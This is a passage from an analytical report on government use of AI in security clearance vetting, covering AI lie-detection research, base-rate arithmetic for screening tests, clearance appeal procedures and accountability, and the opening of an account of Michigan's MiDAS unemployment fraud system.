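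Giving adjudicators access to the full file only partly protects against omissions, since they may seldom open it under time pressure. A better safeguard would be to measure omissions directly. DCSA could ask experienced adjudicators to read a random sample of complete files without the AI's package and list the facts they consider important. It could then count how many of those facts the package left out, counting favorable and unfavorable facts separately because software built to find problems may be worse at finding explanations for them.

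### Screening of academics funded by the Pentagon

The Pentagon's plan to screen academics whose research it funds starts from a weaker position than DCSA, which has trained adjudicators and published criteria. In May 2025, the department's inspector general found that two overseers were not enough to vet more than 27,000 research awards for ties to foreign adversaries, according to Defense News. When the outlet asked about additional staff, a Pentagon official pointed to a January 2026 directive that requires the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to identify "automated vetting and continuous monitoring capabilities" and build a common database of research grants.

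Automation is appealing because the two overseers have little time for each award. To look at every award once a year, each overseer would have to review about 54 every working day, at roughly nine minutes each. If software marked 5 percent of the awards for review, each would have fewer than three a day and could examine them properly. But no one would look at the other 25,650 or so, and the overseers would miss any real problems among them.

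The evidence is also incomplete. The Pentagon's rules require officials to assess what each researcher disclosed about outside funding and affiliations, and co-authorship with a scientist in China is not enough to deny funding. The inspector general found that about 80 percent of the Air Force transactions in its sample lacked documents that can reveal problematic relationships. Software can flag a missing disclosure but cannot assess information that nobody collected, and it may rely instead on publication records because they are easy to obtain.

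Publication records can mislead. In September 2025, Republicans on the House Select Committee on China issued a report, prepared partly with AI tools, alleging that the Pentagon had subsidized 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. Defense News described two errors. The report named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no US authors or federal funding. The report also treated a paper on single-electron transistors by an author linked to the Chinese military as Pentagon-funded, but the paper only cited work the US military had funded.

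In both cases the names were real, but the stated relationship between them was wrong. The committee declined to comment, and it is unclear whether its staff or the AI introduced the errors. The errors show the value of linking each claim to its source, since anyone who opened the transistor paper could have seen that it cited the American research without receiving money for it. Two errors are too few to establish an error rate for the 1,400 papers. The January directive also calls for a year-long damage assessment that will include cases the committee flagged, so officials may have to correct such errors one by one.

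People made similar mistakes before AI. The China Initiative, a Justice Department program under the first Trump administration, brought 77 cases. About 30 percent involved academics accused of not disclosing Chinese partners or funding. Often the academics had no duty to disclose, or the ties did not exist. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told Defense News that investigators had relied on proxies such as co-authorship and nationality, and had mistaken old ties for current ones. He warned that AI trained on publication data could inherit the same assumptions.

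Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who runs a research-security nonprofit, criticizes the plan but would use AI for laborious tasks such as comparing the organizations in a disclosure form with lists of banned entities. He thinks humans must still inspect the results, because some harmful ties never appear in machine-readable records. Cattler argued that automation is necessary because there are so many researchers and so many alerts, which are often duplicates, but he too described the tools as support for human analysts who assess context and intent.

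Outsiders will struggle to judge whether the Pentagon keeps to that division. It told Defense News that it does not disclose the criteria or weights it uses in threat assessments, whether people or machines carry them out. A clearance applicant can read Guideline F and gather documents that address it, but a professor cannot find out how much a joint paper from six years ago will count. Civilian agencies are adopting similar tools. *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026) reported in October that the Transportation Department was using AI to look for links to potential adversaries among applicants for its research grants.

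## AI analysis of polygraph and interview signals

The Pentagon has worked for several years on AI that would estimate whether a person is truthful from their body, face, voice or choice of words. An adjudicator can check a summary of someone's debts against the credit report, but has no document to check these estimates against.

The research grew out of the polygraph, which records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner compares reactions to neutral questions with reactions to probing ones and forms an opinion. The Defense Department gave more than 43,000 polygraph tests in one year, most of them to screen job applicants and existing staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012).

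### The Pentagon's projects

In October 2026 Military Times described DCSA slides, dated 2021 to 2025, that its sister outlet Defense News had obtained through an open records request. The slides show that the Air Force, DCSA and university laboratories had worked since 2019 on AI for "sentiment analysis" and "deceptive speech", under the name Credibility Assessment Modernization.

For the speech work, the Air Force collected "deception-related" text to build a deep learning model, an algorithm that finds patterns in large amounts of data. It trained an early version on text from Twitter, Reddit and other sources. Farakh Zaman of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research said this text taught the algorithms slang and everyday vocabulary, and acknowledged that the algorithms needed rigorous testing before anyone used a prototype. Reddit posts seldom come with a record of whether the writer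 was lying.

A slide from May 2025 shows a computer-generated avatar questioning a clearance applicant. A camera and microphone send video, audio and a transcript to several large language models, which help gauge the applicant's emotional state. A human investigator watches and types questions for the avatar to ask. Military Times' *How AI voicebots threaten the psyche of US service members and spies* (2025) reports that DCSA had already tested an AI voice agent on volunteers, and that a spokesman said the agency developed it to reduce the gender and cultural biases of human interviewers. The tests of one recent prototype excluded volunteers with mental disorders, although real security interviews typically don't exclude such people.

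The budget papers describe a project, called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next, that would combine contactless sensors with AI "scoring algorithms" and "decision aids". The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency requested $6.42 million for fiscal year 2027 and plans to spend about $30.3 million by 2031, according to Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector*. Congress had not approved the money by late September, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, had sought prototypes in 2023. One company it selected, Presage Technologies, claims to measure pulse and breathing with ordinary cameras, and another, Altec Research, tracks facial skin temperature and pore activity, according to Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l'IA*. DefenseScoop reported that the unit wanted scores shown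 on an interface that "supports the adjudication process in real-time", so the intended users may include people other than the examiner in the room.

Eye tracking is the closest to real use. EyeDetect, a commercial product from the Utah company Converus, measures pupil and eye movements while a person answers questions on a screen, then produces a "credibility score". Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* traced the Pentagon's work on eye tracking through several years of budget papers. Testing at the Defense Intelligence Agency had begun by 2022 and gave mixed results. DCSA's credibility assessment center then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a government-owned scoring algorithm, and Congress added $3 million in fiscal 2023. Field trials followed, partly to try the test on a different population.

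By 2025 DCSA had moved nearly $8 million, most of the program's funding, into an account for a system that combines insider-threat data with continuous vetting alerts. Biometric Update concluded that the ideas behind eye tracking were moving into the wider vetting system. The evidence is indirect, since the fiscal 2026 papers list no new money for the eye-tracking project and mention only further data collection.

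### What DCSA ruled out in September 2026

On September 30, 2026, after Defense News asked about critics' concerns, DCSA issued a statement on the project, which it now called "Modernizing Polygraph". It said the project's active research did not use generative AI, large language models, vocal analysis, micro-expression analysis or facial action coding, which classifies facial movements. DCSA said it would "continue to monitor" such methods. It also said that the Air Force and the university that drew the avatar flowchart had no part in the current phase.

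The statement referred to "generative super intelligence, also known as artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, President Trump had signed an order the day before telling executive agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "AI" in official communications, and the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies.

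DCSA did not mention the models that scan speech and text for signs of deception, some of which need not be large language models. It also did not rule out most of what the budget papers describe, because an algorithm that turns heart rate and skin temperature into a score is not generative, and a thermal camera pointed at a face does not analyze expressions. As recently as July, a Pentagon official had defended AI analysis of sentiment and deception and used the names Polygraph+ and Credibility Assessment Modernization interchangeably. DCSA has not explained how "Modernizing Polygraph" relates to either. On October 2 it declined to describe the project's scope or say why it had left out voices and faces.

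### Zaid's distinction between a reading and an opinion

Mark Zaid, a national security attorney who reviewed the slides, told Military Times that the polygraph "is just registering the physiology of the person", and a human examiner then interprets it. With the new tools, AI would interpret the readings and give the examiner an opinion. That concerns Zaid more than the polygraph does, unless science supports the AI's reliability.

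The line is a little less sharp in practice, because software has scored polygraph charts for decades. But Zaid identifies the step that matters for review. Suppose an applicant says she has had no undisclosed contact with foreign officials, and the system reports "deception likely, 0.81". An adjudicator could check several things behind this number:

- whether the interviewer asked the question clearly
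- whether the transcript matches the recording
- whether the sensor was working
- whether her heart rate rose after the question

None of these signals establishes that she lied. Her heart rate may have risen because the question frightened her, or because a colleague had lost his job over a similar question. The software could show which words or part of the face contributed most to the score, but this would explain only how it reached 0.81. The adjudicator would still need to know how often people with that score turn out to be lying, which can't be determined from her file.

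An examiner's opinion has much the same weakness, but a lawyer can ask the examiner why a particular reaction seemed significant and what else might explain it, and the examiner may admit to being unsure.

### Evidence on whether the methods work

David Markowitz, who studies deception at Michigan State University, told Military Times that there are no reliable cues to lying and that he has seen no evidence to the contrary for humans or AI. He specifically doubts that brief facial expressions reveal the truth.

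In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were telling the truth. They varied the topic, how long people spoke, the medium, the proportion of liars and the model's persona. The model's best accuracy was 57.7 percent, for statements about feelings toward friends. Guessing would give 50 percent if half the statements were lies.

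The study had more than 19,000 "AI participants", according to MSUToday (2025). These were simulated judges that all ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, so their number makes the results more precise without showing how other models would do. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model that Google has since replaced. Newer models may do better, but they would still need a cue in the recording that distinguishes liars from nervous people.

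AI systems also differ in the direction of their errors. Markowitz and Levine's model was more likely than humans to judge that people were lying, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which several chatbots judged nearly every message to be true, even when the prompt encouraged suspicion. Whether the chatbots posed as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference. A chatbot that believed everyone would catch no liars, but it would still be right 99 percent of the time in a group with 1 percent liars.

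Software trained to find patterns in written statements has sometimes done better than people. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* acknowledges this but says the advantage is rarely large enough for researchers to abandon human judgment.

The sensors also have a weak record. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, examined radar, thermal imaging, eye tracking and laser measurement of the heartbeat. According to FAS (2021), they found that most such methods were unproven for detecting deception and none were mature. They called voice stress analysis "useless".

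More data may not solve the problem, because researchers seldom have the right kind. The Pentagon official said in July that the models learned mainly from laboratory studies with volunteers. Researchers know which volunteers lied because they set up the lies, but the volunteers' careers do not depend on the result. Careers can depend on real clearance interviews, but nobody knows for certain who lied in them. Marion Oswald of Northumbria University makes this objection in Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026). A model trained on past polygraph verdicts would learn to predict examiners' opinions, just as the eVetting tests measured agreement with adjudicators.

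### The base-rate calculation

A test that is usually right can still flag mostly truthful people when few people are lying. Suppose 10,000 people take a test, 1 percent of them lie, and the test is right 75 percent of the time for liars and truthful people alike. It flags 75 of the 100 liars and 2,475 of the 9,900 truthful people, so about 3 percent of the 2,550 people it flags are liars.

The DCSA slides give 75 percent as a goal for software that interprets an interviewee's feelings, not as a measure of how well any system detects lies. Software could meet that goal by correctly reporting that an applicant is afraid, and the adjudicator would still not know whether she was lying. Markowitz doubts claims of 75 percent accuracy for AI lie detection, so the example probably assumes too high an accuracy.

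The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It set the test's threshold first to catch most of the spies, then to spare most of the innocent.

| | 75% test, 100 deceptive | Council's test, sensitive setting, 10 spies | Council's test, strict setting, 10 spies |
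|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 2,550 | 1,606 | 41 |
| Deceptive people or spies among them | 75 | 8 | 2 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 2.9% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Deceptive people or spies missed | 25 | 2 | 8 |

The council's example assumes a more accurate test than the first example does, but spies are ten times rarer in it than liars are in the first. The strict setting reduces false alarms from 1,598 to 39 but misses eight of the ten spies. Every threshold involves this trade-off between false alarms and missed spies. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees, according to Congressional Research Service (2007). The Energy Department, which had commissioned the study, later stopped using the polygraph for general screening without specific cause, according to FAS's *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce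 Polygraph Testing*.

The American Polygraph Association claims that polygraph tests are 80 to 94 percent accurate. If the Defense Department still gives 43,000 tests a year and almost everyone is truthful, error rates of 6 to 20 percent would produce roughly 2,600 to 8,600 false alarms a year.

Polygraphs do better with questions about a specific incident, and JASON put their performance on those well above chance. But investigators can turn such a test into screening by giving it to everyone who had access. In August 2026 they tested about 50 people on the Joint Staff over press leaks, according to Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*. If one of the 50 was the source, a test that is right 75 percent of the time would on average flag about 12 innocent people.

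### Why a human reviewer cannot repair the measure

The same arithmetic shows what a flag should mean to the person who receives it. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the chance that the test flags a liar divided by the chance that it flags a truthful person. For the 75 percent test the ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so a flag changes the odds of deception from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99. For a test no better than a coin toss the ratio is 1, and the flag changes nothing. Military Times puts current AI analysis of speech, voices and faces at about 50:50.

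A careful reviewer cannot raise that ratio by studying the score longer. Without validation, they do not know whether the ratio is 1 or 3, so they cannot tell how much weight to give the flag. They could sensibly ignore the score and decide from other evidence, but then the AI would have contributed nothing to the decision.

A second interview can help if the interviewer has some independent way of finding the truth. Suppose an interviewer sees all 2,550 flagged people and is also right 75 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to the machine's. About 675 people would remain under suspicion, of whom 56 (8 percent) would be deceptive. That improvement comes entirely from the interviewer, and one who judges by nervousness would probably repeat the machine's mistakes. In either case, nobody would interview the 25 deceptive people the machine had passed.

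The interviewer may also defer to the machine, which is known as automation bias. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that offered people a lie-detection algorithm with 67 percent accuracy, without telling them the figure. Only a minority chose to use it, but those who did almost always accepted its answer. An examiner whose screen already shows the score cannot choose whether to receive it. The title of a later study, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), describes the opposite mistake. Reviewers need evidence besides the score to tell a good accusation from a bad one.

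### The case for AI as an aid to questioning

Supporters claim less than the phrase "lie detector" suggests. The Pentagon official said AI offers "standardized, objective data analysis" and called it a "force multiplier" for human investigators, who remain essential for reasoning about context. Zaman thinks the algorithms may give investigators a more objective baseline and identify topics that need clarification.

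Standardization would be a benefit, because two examiners can read one chart differently, while software gives the same chart the same score every time. Researchers can also run an algorithm on thousands of recordings to check for unequal error rates, which is much harder to do with an examiner. Combining several measurements might make the test harder to cheat. With the present polygraph, for instance, people can press on a tack in their shoe to exaggerate their reactions to neutral questions. Greg Rinckey, a former Army lawyer who represents clearance holders, told Military Times that any more reliable test would be "a step up" from today's outdated equipment, though he asked what research has found about its accuracy.

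A consistent score can still be wrong. Nextgov's *DOE reduces use of polygraph technology* (2006) quotes Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the National Research Council's study, as saying of computer scoring that "the computer isn't fixing the physiology". A consistent system could also treat some people unfairly every time. The Justice Department has warned that emotion recognition can discriminate against capable workers with intellectual or developmental disabilities, and the volunteer tests that excluded people with mental disorders cannot show how such a system would treat those people.

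The argument about follow-up questions is stronger because they can lead to facts that an adjudicator can check. When a polygraph produces a "significant response", the examiner asks for an explanation, and many people then volunteer derogatory information about themselves. If someone admits to a foreign bank account, investigators can look for it.

But a useless device could also produce admissions if people believed in it, which was the point of JASON's joke about the box. DCSA could test whether the AI adds anything by having it choose the follow-up topics in half of a set of interviews and choosing them at random in the other half, without telling the interviewers which was which. If the AI's topics led to more admissions that investigators could confirm, that would show the AI has some value as a source of questions, but not that a high score is evidence of lying.

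Follow-up also harms people who have nothing to admit. A former CIA officer who oversaw personnel vetting wrote in the Hindustan Times article that agencies had halted clearances after an examiner flagged elevated reactions, even when no one ever documented disqualifying behavior. If about 3 percent of flags were correct, 2,475 of the 2,550 people flagged would have nothing to admit. Any remaining doubt would count against them, and no document could show that their reactions were innocent.

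It is unclear whether SEAD 4's limit on adverse action based on polygraph charts alone also covers an eye-tracking score or an avatar's estimate of someone's emotions. The Department of Defense's *Polygraph and Credibility Assessment (PCA) Procedures* (2010) applies to "other approved credibility assessment tools" as well as the polygraph, so the Pentagon already has a category for new devices. Biometric Update found nothing in SEAD 4 that authorizes adjudicators to use eye-movement metrics or algorithmic deception scores as evidence, and argued that the Director of National Intelligence would probably need to issue new policy before they could. Biometric Update asked DCSA whether it expected such a policy, and the agency referred the question to the director's office.

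## Appeals against clearance denials and who answers for the decision

An applicant's main chance to challenge anything in a clearance file, from a credit report to an AI summary, comes when the government proposes to deny or revoke the clearance. Employees of defense contractors have the fullest procedure. Its rules date from 1992, and the current text is in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) under *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Program* (1992).

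### From the Statement of Reasons to the Appeal Board

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), a legal office within the Defense Department, runs the process. A contested case has five stages:

1. The government sends a Statement of Reasons, which must be as detailed as national security permits. Under the regulation DOHA issues it, but in recent cases DCSA has done so.
2. The applicant has 20 days to reply under oath, and must admit or deny each allegation. A general denial does not count. Anyone who wants a hearing has to ask for it in the reply, and DOHA may deny a clearance to someone who does not answer.
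3. An administrative judge holds a hearing, or decides from the documents if neither side asked for one. A government lawyer, called Department Counsel, must prove any allegation that the applicant disputes. The applicant has to explain or mitigate the rest, and bears the final burden of persuading the judge. Both sides can cross-examine witnesses.
4. The judge writes a decision, with findings of fact and a conclusion on the allegations. DOHA publishes a redacted copy.
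5. Either side has 15 days to appeal to DOHA's Appeal Board, which accepts no new evidence. The board asks whether the evidence reasonably supports the findings, whether the judge followed the procedure, and whether the conclusions were arbitrary or contrary to law.

An applicant who loses must wait a year before reapplying, and the employer has to start the new application.

Service members and civilian employees have a weaker form of appeal. A judge from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals hears their case but only recommends an outcome to an appeals board in the person's own branch of the department, according to the office's *Personal Appearance Program*.

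### A decision from June 2026

In *ISCR Case No. 24-02477* (June 2026), administrative judge Wilford Ross granted a clearance to a cyber systems engineer who had missed required security checks. The engineer had belonged to a three-person team that audited computers at an Air Force base for signs of intrusion. In the second half of 2022, the team stopped the daily audits. The Air Force found long periods without audits in the logs and accused him of "willful negligence". He lost his access to the base and then his job.

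The engineer represented himself. He argued that the computers had not recorded his work properly, that the team's informal leader had switched them to weekly audits, and that the audits in question were not his responsibility. Ross answered each argument and cited the exhibits and transcript pages he relied on. He accepted that there was some evidence of technical faults, but the engineer could not explain months without a single recorded audit. There was also evidence that the leader had changed the schedule, and the engineer's supervisor had admitted that management was partly responsible. But all three team members knew that the audits were due daily, so dividing the work among themselves did not excuse the engineer.

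Ross then applied the guidelines on personal conduct and on handling protected information. The engineer had been negligent in going along with the change, which met a disqualifying condition under each guideline. But more than three years had passed, the remote training and supervision had been inadequate, and the engineer now worked closely with his managers and trained new staff. These facts matched mitigating conditions about the passage of time, unclear instructions and a good response to correction.

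Because Ross gave reasons, a reader can find weak points in them. He wrote in his findings of fact that the supervisor discovered the missed audits, but in his analysis he attributed the discovery to the engineer's request to management for clarification. The two accounts may be compatible, though Department Counsel could raise the difference on appeal.

Another judge, LaFaye (2026), refused a clearance in March in *ISCR Case No. 24-01752*. The applicant had twice answered "no" when asked whether he had ever been hospitalized for a mental health condition, although he had been in a psychiatric hospital twice in 2017. The government alleged that he had falsified his answers. He said he had read the questions too quickly and thought they concerned current treatment. Software could easily find the mismatch, but deciding whether he lied depends partly on how he answers questions in person, and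 the Appeal Board defers to the judge on credibility. LaFaye found he had mitigated the concern about his mental health, but not wider concerns about criminal conduct, sexual behavior and personal conduct.

Both applicants waited more than a year between the Statement of Reasons and the decision, partly because a government shutdown furloughed the judges for six weeks.

### The limit on court review

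The internal appeal matters more because courts seldom examine the merits of a clearance decision. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy denied Thomas Egan a clearance because of past drinking problems and criminal convictions, two of which he had not disclosed, and he then lost his job as a laborer at a submarine base. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could not review the substance of the denial. The board could check whether the Navy had denied the clearance and whether Egan could have moved to a job that did not need one.

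Justice Blackmun wrote for the majority that no one has a "right" to a clearance. He reasoned that granting one involves predicting a person's behavior, and that people with expertise in protecting classified information must make that prediction. He added that these decisions should err, if they must, on the side of denial.

Lower courts have extended the principle. In June 2026 a federal judge in Florida, Kyle Dudek, ruled that he had no jurisdiction over a claim by Kelli-Ann Reilly, who had worked at the FBI for 26 years, that the bureau revoked her clearance to punish her political views. He called the allegation "profoundly troubling", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026). Precedent in his circuit also bars review of suspensions and investigations, so an applicant there probably could not go to court over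 an AI flag that led to a suspension. The Seventh Circuit held in April that *Egan* limits review without removing jurisdiction, but the employee in that case still lost, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

Some claims do succeed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) blocked the summary revocation of the clearance held by Mark Zaid, the attorney who reviewed the Pentagon's polygraph slides, finding that he was likely to succeed on multiple claims. The court joined several others that had stopped the government from using revocations to punish lawyers for representing its opponents. But the government has argued that courts could not intervene even if the president revoked a clearance because someone refused to pay a $1 million bribe, as Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power in BigLaw Executive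 Order Appeal*.

Two appeals decisions suggest how courts might treat AI. The D.C. Circuit has allowed constitutional challenges to the "methods used to gather information" for clearance decisions, according to FEDweek. In *Mowery* (2022), the Fourth Circuit refused to examine a CIA psychological evaluation because it assessed the applicant's reliability and judgment. The CIA said the evaluation was not part of a formal clearance denial, but the court looked at its function, according to National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*. If courts applied both decisions to software, they might review how it collects records but refuse to review its score for a person's trustworthiness, which the applicant is least able to check.

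A lawyer could respond that Blackmun's argument depends on expert judgment, and that an adjudicator who merely repeats a model's output exercises none. The government could answer that choosing and supervising the model also takes expertise. The applicant would have difficulty proving that the adjudicator merely repeated the output, because that would require examining the decision that *Egan* shields from review.

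### The end of DCSA's own hearings

Until February 2026, DCSA held its own hearings for service members, civilian employees and contractors who needed access to certain intelligence information. DCSA's *Security Review Proceedings FAQ* (2026) describes a much more limited procedure than the one for other contractors.

| | DOHA contractor hearing | DCSA hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Who presides | Administrative judge | Senior adjudicator |
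| Witnesses | Both sides can call and cross-examine them | None |
| Applicant's lawyer | Can represent the applicant | Can advise, and comment briefly at the end |
| Record | Word-for-word transcript | Summary drafted with contractor support and approved by the adjudicator |

On February 6, Earl Matthews, general counsel of the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), ended the program in the department's *Legal Determination* (2026). A 1995 executive order entitles people facing denial or revocation of a clearance to appear before an authority "other than the investigating entity". President Trump made DCSA the government's main investigating agency in 2019, so Matthews concluded that DCSA could not also hold the hearings. DCSA could not solve the problem by delegating its investigations to one of its own subunits.

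Matthews also found that DCSA had broken rules on access to counsel, witness testimony and timely disclosure of evidence, and had let officials who were not properly appointed issue decisions. He suspended the hearings at once, sent pending cases to DOHA, and voided every decision based on a DCSA hearing. DOHA must review past refusals for denials of due process. It must also review past approvals for errors that may have harmed national security, so some people who won could face a second hearing. Agency heads keep their power to suspend or deny access at any time.

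A Justice Department opinion in May extended the principle to intelligence organizations that conduct supplemental investigations of their own staff, ClearanceJobs reported. T. Elliot Gaiser, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that a separate authority can take "a fresh view of the evidence".

DOHA is separate from the investigators but part of the department. Under the regulation, the general counsel designates its judges, the members of its Appeal Board and the government lawyers who argue against applicants. The general counsel must also ensure that the judges are independent enough to be impartial.

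### When AI has prepared the file

A judge who is independent of DCSA can still depend on the records DCSA selects. If software left a repayment agreement out of the file, the judge would not see it there, and the applicant would be the person most likely to notice that it was missing.

In the invented case of the applicant with the hospital bill, the AI-written recommendation claimed that she had "concealed" a debt of $2,100. If DCSA copied this claim into the Statement of Reasons, she could deny it and submit the repayment agreement, and Department Counsel would have to prove the claim with more than the credit report. A hearing can therefore correct an AI error well, as long as the error appears in the allegations or the applicant knows about it from another source.

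The hearing would be less useful against an error that had affected what investigators looked into. Suppose the software linked her to a stranger's bankruptcy, and investigators then questioned her employer about her finances. By the hearing, they might have dropped the bankruptcy but kept a critical remark from the employer. She could dispute the remark but might never learn why they had questioned her employer.

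Appeals also correct only mistaken denials. Nobody challenges an approval in their own favor, so problems missed in an approval never reach a judge this way. The Appeal Board takes no new evidence, so an applicant who learned of a software fault after the hearing could not present it there. If the board upheld the decision, she would normally have to wait out the year before reapplying.

### Records, reasons and disclosure

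A named person must make the decision and have the power to reject the AI's output. Judges at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) sign their decisions. An adjudicator who needs a supervisor's permission to disagree with the software, but not to agree with it, has less power than their signature implies.

The reasons should also hold up without the AI's output. One way to test this is to delete every statement that relies on the AI and check whether the documents and testimony still support the decision. Ross's decision passes a similar test for the disputed computer logs. He wrote that it did not matter whether the team had audited weekly, as the engineer claimed, or not at all, as the company claimed, because the daily audits had lapsed either way. A weakness of the test is that an adjudicator who starts from a recommendation to deny may find respectable reasons for it afterwards.

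DCSA would need to store the output exactly as the adjudicator saw it, along with the model version, the model's instructions and input documents, and any edits the adjudicator made. Running the software again would not reliably reproduce that output. More than a year can pass before a judge rules, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model. Even the same model may summarize the same file differently each time.

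Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a federal agency that investigates crimes such as smuggling and trafficking, already asks for much of this. FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says* reports that Peter Hatch, a senior official in HSI's intelligence office, said the agency looks for tools with outputs it can audit and source documents it can open. Investigators must document their use of AI in building a case and disclose it in their reports. Hatch's account does not establish that HSI's tools meet its demands. HSI also treats some of its tools as support rather than a principal basis for decisions, which exempts them from stricter federal safeguards.

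HSI has a strong reason to keep records because its emails, notes, and AI inputs and outputs are all subject to discovery, the process by which a party to a court case obtains the other side's evidence. Clearance applicants have much weaker discovery rights. Under the eCFR, they can obtain only unprivileged material that DOHA controls, which may well exclude DCSA's software logs.

No published rule appears to require DCSA to tell an applicant that AI helped prepare the file. The contractor regulation guarantees notice of the reasons for a proposed denial, but its authors wrote it long before such tools existed and it does not mention them. DCSA lets people request their adjudicative records under the Privacy Act, which might produce an AI summary if the agency had kept one, but an applicant would first have to suspect that it existed. (European law gives people a right to an explanation of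 some automated decisions.)

It is also unclear how the existing evidence rules apply to an AI evidence package. A judge can accept ordinary official records without a witness to authenticate them, but a report of a background investigation needs one. An AI summary of an investigation is more like that report than an ordinary official record, so the stricter rule seems appropriate. Department Counsel could avoid the question by submitting only the underlying documents. This would protect the applicant from unsupported claims but also hide the software's role in selecting the evidence.

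Officials may object that disclosure would teach people how to evade the checks. When a judge considers secret evidence, either classified records or statements from an informant whom the applicant cannot question, the regulation already requires that the applicant receive as full a summary as national security allows. Only the Secretary of Defense or an agency head can then make a final decision against the applicant, after personally reviewing the record. A similar rule for undisclosed AI scores would discourage agencies from relying on them, since few agency heads would want to review such cases one by one.

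Finally, someone has to answer for the tool. A judge can correct one applicant's file but has no authority over the software that produced it. If the software regularly merged separate loans from the same bank, each applicant would have to discover the fault alone. An official responsible for the tool could suspend it, track the errors found in hearings, and search for other files with the same fault. Matthews's determination did something similar for the DCSA hearings by stopping the program and ordering the agency to identify every decided case. DCSA could identify the cases affected by a faulty model only if it knew which files each version had processed.

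Applicants currently bear most of the cost of official mistakes. Someone who wins a clearance on appeal can claim lost earnings only with clear and convincing evidence that the department was grossly negligent, and cannot recover legal fees. A software error that officials had made a reasonable effort to prevent would probably not count as gross negligence.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming a decider can also put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots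 suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose instruments gave confusing readings.

Adjudicators could easily be held responsible for errors they had little power to prevent. Managers choose the software, suppliers design it, and agency targets set the pace of work, but the adjudicator's name goes on the decision. If the software omits a document and the adjudicator has no time to search for it, the fact that a human made the decision does little to explain the error.

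The engineer in Ross's case had a related experience, although no AI was involved. The Air Force and his employer knew about the technical problems but still held him responsible, and he lost his job. Ross agreed that the engineer had been negligent, but also considered the poor training and supervision. Ross wrote that the record did not show whether the engineer's confusion about his duties was his own fault, management's, or both.

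Defenders of having a named person decide can reply that applicants are worse off when responsibility is spread across a supplier, a data team and a policy office, because each can refer them to another. A named person can explain why they discounted a repayment plan, admit that they overlooked it, or change their mind. The engineer won his case before a judge who was obliged to answer his arguments.

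That reply is persuasive about the applicant's interests, but it does not settle what the adjudicator deserves. It also depends on the applicant being able to reach the right person. At a DOHA hearing, the applicant faces a judge and a government lawyer, and the regulation does not require the adjudicator who first accepted the AI's summary to testify. A stored record would help both the applicant and the adjudicator. If it showed that the software had left out the repayment agreement and that the adjudicator had ten minutes for the file, the judge could correct the decision and the agency could question whoever chose the software and set the time limit.

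## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people guilty of benefit fraud. The Defense Department's eAdjudication can only approve a file, but MiDAS could find against someone, impose a penalty and start collecting the money without an employee considering whether the person had lied.

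Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment that resulted from an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. Someone who misreads a form may have to repay money but has not committed fraud. MiDAS used fixed if-then rules, which the agency called logic trees, and could not determine intent.

### From a mismatch to a penalty

The fullest account of the process is in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's December 2020 ruling, *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. Some cases began when a former employer objected to a claim, for example by saying the person had quit. Others began when MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported each quarter with the weeks in which someone had drawn benefits. If an employer gave only a total for the quarter, the software divided it by 13 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every week.

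In a later appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw), a dissenting judge gave an example of this "income spreading". A woman draws benefits in January, finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. The software credits her with $100 for every week of the quarter, so her January benefits look improper even if everything she reported was true.

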